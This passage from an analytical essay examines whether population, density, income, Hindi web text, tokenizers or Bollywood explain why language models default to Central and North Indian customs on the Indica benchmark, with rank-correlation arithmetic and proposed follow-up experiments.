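| East | 0.82 | 316 | 460 | ₹120,000 |
| West | 0.73 | 175 | 340 | ₹290,000 |

The populations and densities come from the 2011 census, the last one India completed. The income figures are rough estimates of net domestic product per head in 2023–24, with each state weighted by its 2011 population. The East includes the north-eastern states. Without them it would have 270 million people and a density of about 650.

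The East is the densest region in both versions, yet the models picked its practices 18 per cent less often than expected. The South and West are the richest regions, and the models under-selected both, the West most of all. Central India, which all eight models selected most often, is one of the two poorest regions in either version. Without Uttar Pradesh, it is also by far the least densely populated.

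### Rank correlations

A rank correlation puts a number on this. Spearman's version, the usual one, ranks the regions from highest to lowest on each of two measures and compares the ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a region's two ranks and *n* is the number of regions. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

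With Uttar Pradesh counted in the North, Central India ranks first for selection and fifth for density, so its rank difference *d* is 4. The East ranks fourth for selection and first for density, and the West ranks fifth and fourth. The North and South each have the same rank on both measures. The squared differences add up to 16 + 9 + 1 = 26, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − (6 × 26)/120 = −0.3.

| Predictor | Uttar Pradesh in the North | Uttar Pradesh in Central India |
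|---|---|---|
| Total population | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Population density | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Income per head | −0.2 | −0.2 to −0.5 |

The last entry is a range because Central India and the East are then too close in income to rank with confidence. If Indica's East excludes the north-eastern states, the second figure for total population rises to 0.3, the best result for any of these predictors. Using density to predict India's default region would have wrongly given the East, and using income would have wrongly given the South.

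### What five regions can and can't rule out

These correlations don't show that density and wealth are irrelevant, because with five regions only a perfect match or a perfect reversal can be significant at the 5 per cent level. Five regions can be ranked in 120 orders, so an unrelated predictor has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the models' ranking and the same chance of reversing it. A perfect match therefore has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. If two neighbouring regions swap places, ρ falls to 0.9 and the p-value rises to 10/120, or 0.083.

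(A researcher who had predicted the direction in advance could use a one-sided test, which would allow one such swap, with a p-value of 0.042.)

A real but moderate link between wealth and selection could easily produce a correlation of −0.2 in a sample this small. The Indian data show only that neither population density nor economic status works as a simple rule, and guessing the default region of a new country would require such a rule.

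Total population, density and wealth could also affect a model for different reasons. More people will usually write more about their own customs, and that writing may enter the training text. Richer people are more likely to be online and to publish. The case for density is weaker, because spreading the same people over twice as much land would halve the density without changing what they write. The three measures rank India's regions differently. The North or the East has the largest population, the East has the highest density, and the South has the highest income.

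The regional rankings also depend on where the borders are drawn. Moving Uttar Pradesh from the North to Central India triples Central India's population and doubles its density. Central India then rises from last to second on both measures, and the North falls to last.

Income can also vary widely within a region. Delhi and Uttar Pradesh both belong to the North in one version, but Delhi's income per head is about five times as high. If the five Northern participants all came from Delhi and its suburbs, the region's average income would be a poor measure of the income of the people whose customs entered the answer key.

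A pattern between countries, such as Mor-Lan and colleagues' link with the number of speakers, need not hold within one. An invented example shows how the two can come apart:

| Region | Income | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, richer region | 60 | 30% |
| Country A, poorer region | 50 | 40% |
| Country B, richer region | 20 | 10% |
| Country B, poorer region | 10 | 20% |

Across all four regions, income and selection have a rank correlation of 0.6. Within each country, though, the model selects the poorer region more often. This could happen if models contained much more information about rich countries but associated "traditional" customs with the countryside.

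A predictor chosen after the results are known has not been tested. If someone tries ten unrelated statistics, such as rainfall, literacy and the number of airports, the chance that at least one matches or exactly reverses the order of the five regions is about 15 per cent, assuming the statistics are independent of one another. Reporting only that statistic would make it look like an explanation. The Chinese prediction is less open to this problem because Madhusudan and colleagues published it without any Chinese results.

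### Selection compared with population

The population figures can also show whether the models chose Central and North India more often than the population there would justify. The shares of choices below are averages over the eight models.

| Region | Share of choices | Share of population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, without Uttar Pradesh | 27.0% | 8.1% | 3.3 |
| Central, with Uttar Pradesh | 27.0% | 24.6% | 1.1 |
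| North, with Uttar Pradesh | 23.9% | 30.5% | 0.8 |
| North, without Uttar Pradesh | 23.9% | 14.0% | 1.7 |
| North and Central together | 50.9% | 38.6% | 1.3 |
| South | 18.5% | 20.9% | 0.9 |
| East | 15.5% | 26.1% | 0.6 |
| West | 15.0% | 14.4% | 1.0 |

The separate figures for the North and Central India are almost useless because they depend so heavily on which region includes Uttar Pradesh. Wherever the state is placed, the two regions together have 39 per cent of India's people and received 51 per cent of the choices. Population alone therefore does not explain why the pair was chosen more often than uniform selection would predict.

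Among the other regions, the West is no longer under-selected by this standard, while the East does much worse than before. This comparison is rough, since a proper one would calculate the expected counts question by question, allowing for blanks in the answer key and for shared options. The blanks can't explain much of the East's shortfall, however, because Indica's own expected counts already allow for them and still give the East 19 per cent.

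### Wealth and density in earlier work

The idea of comparing a model's preferences with wealth and density predates Indica. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) tested how five models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, rated places on qualities such as intelligence and morality. Each prompt contained a location's coordinates, its address and a list of nearby places, and the model replied with a number from 0.0 to 9.9. The study's maps used about 2,000 locations around the world.

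The ratings all correlated positively with the infant survival rate, a stand-in for social and economic conditions. The correlations ranged from 0.10, for GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of morality, to 0.70, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of intelligence. The 0.10 figure is misleading because it uses only the model's most probable rating. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, raised that correlation to 0.55.

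Their bias score multiplies three things:

bias score = rank correlation with a yardstick × average deviation of the ratings × (answer rate)²

A model can get a low score by giving every place a similar rating or by often declining to answer. Infant survival was the standard yardstick, but population density was proposed as an alternative for detecting a preference for cities. Infant survival predicted the ratings better than population density, the brightness of lights at night, or the share of built-up land did.

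Worldwide, prosperity was a better predictor than density. But much of that result reflects differences between continents, with low ratings in Africa and South Asia and high ones in North America and Europe, so it gives little reason to expect prosperity to be the better predictor within India.

The study also suggests a problem with using census figures as a predictor. The models consistently underestimated the population density of places in India and Africa relative to the rest of the world. If density affects a model's choices through what it has learned about a place, the model's estimate of density may matter more than the actual figure.

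### Judging people from Chinese provinces

Di and colleagues provide the best evidence about wealth within a single country. In their July 2026 study, six models rated people from China's 34 provincial-level regions ("provinces" for short) and chose between pairs of them. Three of the models were Chinese (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.2) and three were American (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). The main prompts were in Chinese, and the researchers repeated every evaluation five times.

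The ratings ran from 1 to 5. Four of the eight traits measured warmth (e.g. friendliness and trustworthiness), and the other four measured competence (e.g. intelligence and ambition).

The choices covered nine tasks, three each on education, work and social life. Each pair of the 34 provinces appeared in both orders, giving 34 × 33 = 1,122 choices per task and 10,098 per model. A province's score is the share of its 66 comparisons that it won.

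The researchers then compared the scores with three official statistics for 2024. They left out Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, whose figures aren't comparable, and used the remaining 31 provinces. The table gives the average rank correlation across the six models.

| Statistic | Warmth | Competence | Education | Work | Social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total GDP | −0.33 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
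| Income per head | −0.31 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Broadband connections | −0.21 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

All six models rated people from provinces with larger economies as more competent, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.85. The negative correlation between GDP and warmth is much less certain. With 31 provinces, a single correlation must exceed about 0.36 in absolute value to be significant, and only those for GLM (−0.40) and Gemini (−0.54) do.

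GDP here is the size of a province's whole economy, so it reflects population as well as wealth. Henan, for example, has the sixth-largest GDP of the 31 provinces but ranks 22nd for income per head. The correlation of 0.81 is therefore not purely evidence about wealth, although income per head also correlates strongly with competence, at 0.68. The number of broadband connections is also a total, so it too reflects population. The three statistics overlap, and Di and colleagues correlate each one with the scores separately, which can't show how much any of them would matter if the other two were equal.

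One exception was GLM's choice of a student for an international exchange. It picked the student from Xinjiang, in the far west, in every comparison, and the student from Beijing in only 15 per cent. Its choices on this task correlated negatively with both GDP (−0.35) and income (−0.32). This may reflect a preference for students from less privileged places, but the study doesn't test this.

### Who delivers the parcels

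The work tasks involved choosing which of two people was more likely to have a certain job. The jobs came from lists of low, middle and high status. The low-status list included couriers, cleaners and construction workers, and the high-status list included lawyers, physicians and investment managers. The "work" score averages the three levels, so a province can score well when its people are chosen as couriers as well as lawyers.

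Splitting the score by status gives a clearer picture:

| Model | Low-status jobs and income | Low-status jobs and GDP | High-status jobs and income |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | −0.41 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.41 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | −0.35 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

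For high-status jobs, every model strongly favoured people from richer provinces. For low-status jobs, four of the six leaned toward poorer provinces, although only the correlations for GLM and DeepSeek are significant. The overall correlation between work and income (0.51) is therefore weaker than the correlation for high-status jobs alone.

Income alone can't explain which regions the models choose for low-status jobs. Henan and Tibet have almost the same income per head, about 31,500 yuan, but all six models chose the person from Henan in at least 97 per cent of comparisons and the person from Tibet in between 0 and 21 per cent. Henan is one of China's most populous provinces, and Tibet is the least populous. The models may be picking provinces they associate with many couriers and builders, which would favour large provinces. The positive correlations with GDP also fit this explanation.

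A model's choice of region could also be a reasonable guess about the world. If people from Henan are more likely to work as couriers, a model that picks Henan for a courier is answering correctly. The choice is harder to defend this way in the education tasks, because the prompts describe the two students as identical except for their province.

### Why this doesn't reveal a default region

Di and colleagues' results support wealth as a predictor of how models judge people from named provinces. They don't test which province's customs a model assumes when a question names none, because the prompts supply the place names. (The preference for richer places in Kerche and colleagues' comparisons has the same limitation.)

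The favoured province also depends on the question. GPT-5.4 rated people from Sichuan the friendliest and people from Shanghai and Hong Kong the most capable. It always chose the person from Beijing for high-status jobs and nearly always chose the one from Henan or Sichuan for low-status jobs. Wealth has a strong positive link with some of these judgements and a negative link with others. The study does not show which of them a question about customs would resemble. A model that associates customs with tradition and family warmth might favour poorer provinces.

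### A fair test of the prediction for China

Madhusudan and colleagues propose repeating their procedure in China with six regions, each expected to be selected about 16.7 per cent of the time. Di and colleagues' statistics show the East's advantages. The table groups provinces into the regions where Chinese statistics usually place them.

| Region | Share of GDP | Income per head in the middle province (yuan) | Broadband connections (millions) |
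|---|---|---|---|
| East | 39% | 47,900 | 224 |
| South Central | 26% | 35,900 | 182 |
| North | 12% | 40,100 | 78 |
| Southwest | 11% | 31,400 | 93 |
| Northwest | 6% | 30,900 | 53 |
| Northeast | 5% | 31,300 | 40 |

The East ranks first on every measure, so if models did favour Eastern practices, nobody could tell which advantage explained it. Using six regions instead of five also barely helps, because a rank correlation would still have to be at least 0.886 to be significant.

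Using the 31 provinces as units would help with both problems. A correlation of about 0.36 would then be significant, and the study would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The real chance would be somewhat lower because neighbouring provinces share customs and aren't fully independent. Provinces also separate the predictors better. Henan is far denser than Inner Mongolia but poorer. Tianjin is rich but has a small population for a Chinese province. Shanghai and Jiangxi are both in the East, but income per head is about two and a half times as high in Shanghai. If models favoured the East but picked Jiangxi's customs more often than Shanghai's, wealth would be a poor explanation.

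No multiple-choice question could offer 31 practices, but 31 questions with six provinces each are enough for every pair of provinces to appear together exactly once. It would be hard to find questions on which the right six provinces each have an agreed custom and all six customs differ, so researchers would need a large pool of questions and would have to settle for an approximate balance. They would also need many more participants than Indica had, ideally in two separate panels per province.

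A multinomial model with question effects could estimate each province's pull on the models' choices. Relating these estimates to population, density and income together would show whether income still matters among provinces of similar population and density. The researchers should publish the list of provinces that count as the East, the three statistics and the analysis plan before collecting any answers. The prediction fails if the East does not rank first among the regions.

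They would also have to decide what counts as favouring the East. The region has about 30 per cent of China's people, so a model that chose regions in proportion to population would have a selection ratio of about 1.8 against equal selection among six regions. A ratio of 1.5 would look like a strong preference for the East by Indica's standard, even though the model would be picking Eastern customs less often than the region's share of the population would predict.

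Asking the same models to rate the people of each province for warmth and competence would connect this test to Di and colleagues' work with little extra work. The researchers could then check whether the models assume the customs of the provinces they rate highest. If competence ratings followed income but the choice of customs did not, results about how models judge people would be a poor guide to their default regions.

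## Language and training data as an explanation

Neither population density nor income predicts which Indian region models favour. Madhusudan and colleagues explain the tilt toward Central and North India by language instead, and they propose three causes:

- Hindi, the main language of the North and Central states, dominates Indian-language text on the web.
- Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces for a model to read, cut smaller languages into more fragments, so a model learns less from the little text those languages have.
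- Hindi-language media, including Bollywood, dominate the image of India at home and abroad.

The paper presents these causes as established, but Madhusudan and colleagues ran no experiments to test them. Figures from other sources can at least show whether each cause would favour the regions that the models favoured.

### Hindi on the web

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. If most of the wedding customs in its training text come from Hindi-speaking states, those customs are more likely to appear in its answers about Indian weddings.

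Madhusudan and colleagues write that Hindi has 10 to 100 times as much web text as languages such as Assamese, Odia and Kannada. They cite *IndicNLPSuite* (2020), in which Kakwani and colleagues describe AI4Bharat's *IndicCorp*, a corpus they built mainly from news sites. In *IndicCorp*, Hindi has 17 times as much text as Odia and 57 times as much as Assamese, but only 2.6 times as much as Kannada. The gaps are wider in *FineWeb2* (2025), a filtered collection of ordinary web pages, where Hindi has 15 times as many words as Kannada and 33 times as many as Odia.

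The table groups the larger languages by region, using *FineWeb2* for web text and *IndicCorp* for news text. It leaves out Urdu because much Urdu text comes from Pakistan.

| Region | Web text by language (billions of words) | Web total | News total (billions of tokens) | Average selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central and North | Hindi 11.2, Punjabi 0.5 | 11.7 | 2.6 | 1.37 and 1.21 |
| South | Tamil 1.9, Malayalam 1.1, Telugu 0.9, Kannada 0.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
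| East | Bengali 6.2, Odia 0.3 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| West | Marathi 1.5, Gujarati 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.73 |

The web totals come close to the models' ranking, with only the South and East in the wrong order. Even that exception may be an illusion, because Bengali is also the language of Bangladesh, which has more Bengali speakers than India does. If between about 35 and 70 per cent of the Bengali text is Indian, the two rankings match exactly. (Measured in bytes instead of words, which is fairer to southern languages with their long words, the East and South are nearly level even before this adjustment.)

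Hindi also ranks first in other corpora, but the order of the other languages varies. *Chitrakshara* (2026), a collection of web pages with images, has 14.9 billion tokens of Hindi, 4.1 billion of Tamil, 2.9 billion of Bengali and 1.8 billion of Marathi. Models favoured the corresponding regions in the same order. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) lists 17.4 million rows of text for Hindi, 11.5 million for Bengali, 7.8 million for Tamil, 5.9 million for Marathi and 2.0 million for Odia. The news corpus has slightly more text in the four southern languages combined than in Hindi and Punjabi combined.

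The amount of text in each language predicts the Indian ranking better than density or income does. The evidence is thin, because with only four groups an unrelated statistic would match the models' order about 4 per cent of the time, and the adjustment for Bangladesh was made after the ranking was known. Population could also produce much the same pattern. *FineWeb2* contains about seven times as many words of Hindi as of Marathi, but the 2011 census also counted more than six times as many native speakers of Hindi.

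Hindi can't easily explain why Central India leads the North, because both regions use it. It is also the official language of Bihar and Jharkhand, which usually count as Eastern and have over 40 per cent of the East's people. If the models learned Hindi speakers' customs from Hindi text, the East should have benefited too, unless Indica's five Eastern participants mostly came from other states in the region, such as West Bengal.

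Developers can widen Hindi's lead when they choose what to train on. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists 84 billion tokens of Hindi and only 17 billion for Bengali, Urdu, Malayalam and Filipino together. Hindi therefore has at least five times as much text as Bengali there, compared with less than twice as much in *FineWeb2*. According to *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025), developers who support any Indian language tend to choose Hindi, and it was the only one Llama 3.1 supported.

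### The questions were in English

*Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* reports that six major Indian languages, including Hindi, make up only about 0.5 per cent of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that many developers train on. According to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), non-English text makes up about 8 per cent of the training data for Llama 3, the family that includes Indica's Llama 3.3. Indica's questions and answer options were all in English, which limits how much these figures can explain.

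When a model is asked in English about gifts for new parents, it has probably learned most of its answer from English text, such as newspapers, blogs, Wikipedia and posts by emigrants. India itself produces a lot of this text. *IndicCorp* includes 1.22 billion tokens of English from its crawl, more than for any Indian language except Hindi.

English text about India could favor the same regions as Hindi text, or different ones. For example, *The Hindu*, one of the country's best-known English newspapers, is based in Chennai, in the South. To tell whether English text favors the same regions, researchers would have to know how often it describes the customs of each region.

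In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to assign a country or territory to 25.6 per cent of 30.9 billion documents. But India is a single entry in this scheme, and a page's address doesn't show whose customs the page describes. The labels are also rough. When a page declared a country, even high-confidence labels matched it only 41 per cent of the time.

More text in a language doesn't guarantee more information about the people who speak it. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a training corpus in all 22 of India's scheduled languages, with every document translated from English. A developer could use it to multiply the amount of Odia in a model's training data without adding any Odia writer's account of life in Odisha.

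### How tokenizers treat Indian languages

Before a model reads text, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list. To build the list, a program starts with single bytes, the units computers use to store text. It then finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text, joins them into a new piece, and repeats this many thousands of times. Common English words end up as single tokens. A character in the Odia script takes three bytes, and if the sample contains hardly any Odia, those bytes may never be joined.

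Tokenizers can split words into many more tokens in some languages than in others. Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, found that Llama 3.1's tokenizer uses an average of 16.78 tokens per Odia word and 1.24 per English word. The tokenizer of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, uses 6.79 per Odia word. Shravan is promoting a rival tokenizer, but anyone can repeat the count because the tokenizers are public. When a tokenizer splits a word into 17 tokens, a model has to learn to combine them before it can learn what the word means, and less text fits into each training example.

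These figures fit the ranking worse than the amount of text does. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports how many tokens per word one tokenizer needed before its developers improved it:

| Language | Region | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Central and North | 2.05 |
| Bengali | East | 3.06 |
| Marathi | West | 3.10 |
| Gujarati | West | 3.61 |
| Tamil | South | 3.77 |
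| Kannada | South | 3.86 |
| Telugu | South | 3.96 |
| Malayalam | South | 4.97 |

Hindi has the best result, as it should if language and training data explain the bias. But the southern languages have the worst results, even though the models chose Southern practices more readily than Eastern or Western ones. Part of the southern disadvantage comes from measuring per word, since these languages often express in one word what English expresses in several.

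The tokenizer also treats "jewelry" and "bangles" as English words, whichever region they represent. Fragmentation could therefore affect Indica's results only indirectly, by making the model learn less from Tamil or Odia text during training. A few options contain Indian words in Latin letters, such as "Pongal", and a researcher could check whether the tokenizer splits these more than "Diwali". However, the model answers with a letter, so it never has to produce these words.

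A study of a different default, American over British English, suggests that tokenizers are only part of the explanation. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compared forms such as "color" and "colour". Tokenizers generally used fewer tokens for the American form, but even among pairs with equal numbers of tokens, the American form was easier for all ten models tested to predict. Something besides the number of tokens must have produced that preference, most likely the amount of American text in the training data.

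### Bollywood and Hindi media

Bollywood is centred in Mumbai, the capital of Maharashtra, although Madhusudan and colleagues describe Hindi media and Bollywood as centred in North and Central India. Maharashtra is in the West, the region that models under-selected most. If a film industry's location determined which region models chose by default, they should have selected the West often.

The argument has to depend on the films' language and content. A Hindi film made in Mumbai can depict a North Indian wedding, which reviews, plot summaries and fan sites then describe in English. The explanation would therefore work even though Indica's questions were in English. In that respect it is the most promising of the three, but it also has the least evidence, because the paper gives no citation or figure for it.

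Indica's answers could provide a first test. Films show weddings, festivals and clothes far more often than instalment plans or school examinations. If films shape the default, the tilt toward Central and North India should be stronger on the 26 questions about festivals and clothing than on the 21 about finance and education. With so few questions, this test could detect only a large difference. A better test would count how often each region's customs appear in a sample of English plot summaries and check whether models favour the same regions.

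### Asking in other Indian languages

Researchers could also translate the 79 multiple-choice questions into Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Marathi and see whether the default region changes. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, did something similar across countries. They put 20 requests for advice, with no cultural content, to five models in six languages. After translating the replies into English, they had another model judge which culture each reply reflected. Most replies matched the language of the question. (Some may have kept turns of phrase that gave the original language away.)

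Hindi was the only Indian language tested, and "Indian" was a single category, so it is unclear whether a question in Tamil would elicit Tamil customs or Indian customs in general. If it elicited Tamil customs, models would evidently tie some regional knowledge to a language, and Hindi text would be a weaker explanation for a default in English. If Central India led in every language, the default would seem to be shared across languages. That would be consistent with both an influence from Hindi text and a preference for typical answers.

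A weaker tilt in Tamil could simply mean that the model understood the question less well and guessed more. When *Through the Prism of Culture* (2025) tested models on Indian subcultures, most answers got worse in the regional language, which was Tamil for questions about the Kota people of the Nilgiri hills. Models may also fail to follow the instructions, which is why *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) dropped its fully Hindi prompts and kept a version with the question in Hindi and the instructions in English.

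### Counting practices in the training text

A more direct test would count how often each practice appears in connection with India in a model's training text, and compare those counts with the model's choices. The eight models in Indica are unsuitable for this because their developers haven't released the training text. The test could use OLMo 2, whose developers have released theirs.

Nayeem and Rafiei collected 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted them at each stage of model development. American spellings made up 73 to 87 per cent of the matches in six collections of pretraining text, the text from which a model first learns. In 21 datasets for later tuning, American forms made up 65 to 90 per cent. The models then preferred American English when a prompt didn't specify a variety. Asking for British English shifted this preference but didn't always remove it.

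The evidence is correlational because nobody changed the training text to see whether the output changed. Still, the geographic bias is in the same direction at every stage, as one would expect if the data caused it.

Customs are much harder to count in training data than spellings. "Colour" is a British spelling wherever it occurs, but "jewelry" is linked to North India only as an answer to Indica's question about gifts for new parents. Researchers would have to find passages about such gifts in India, then record the gift and, where possible, the region. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) traced models' statements about cultures back to their training text, but it treated India as a single culture.

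Testing this explanation requires checking which region a passage describes as well as which gift it mentions. If "jewelry" is common mainly in passages about North India, the training text is regionally skewed. If it is just as common in passages about the South, the model may have learned accurately that many Indians give jewelry, and Indica's answer key would be too narrow.

### Comparing versions of one model

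Putting the 79 questions to a model before and after tuning would show when the geographic bias appears. If the base model already has it, the pretraining text is the place to look. If it appears only after tuning, the examples and human preferences used in tuning become more likely causes. Mor-Lan and colleagues found more American answers after tuning in every model family, so tuning can strengthen a default. One possible reason is the share of American forms in the tuning data. Nayeem and Rafiei found that these forms made up 76 per cent of the matches in the main instruction-tuning data and 81 per cent in the data on preferences, reward models and safety.

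Models adapted for India offer another comparison. Sarvam-M is a version of Mistral Small tuned for Hindi and nine other languages, while Airavata is tuned for Hindi alone. If Hindi text causes the tilt, adding Hindi should strengthen it, and adding a wide range of Indian languages should strengthen it less or even reduce it. A test would need to compare each adapted model with its base model, because the base models may have different defaults. Adaptation also changes more than the language of the text, so a difference would at most suggest that language is the cause.

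To establish a cause, researchers would have to change the training text deliberately. *MAPLE* (2026) takes a step toward this by adding each document's place of origin during pretraining, then testing whether changing the place changes the model's answers to questions such as which football league is the top division. It uses countries, but the same approach could use Indian states.

The cleanest way to test Indica's explanation would be to train three small models from scratch on the same English text, adding Hindi text to one, an equal amount of Tamil to another and nothing to the third. Researchers would then compare the probabilities each model gives to the regional practices in English. If Hindi raised the probability of Central and Northern practices and Tamil raised that of Southern ones, this would show that training text in Indian languages affects answers in English. If neither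 did, researchers would have to look for the cause in the English text.
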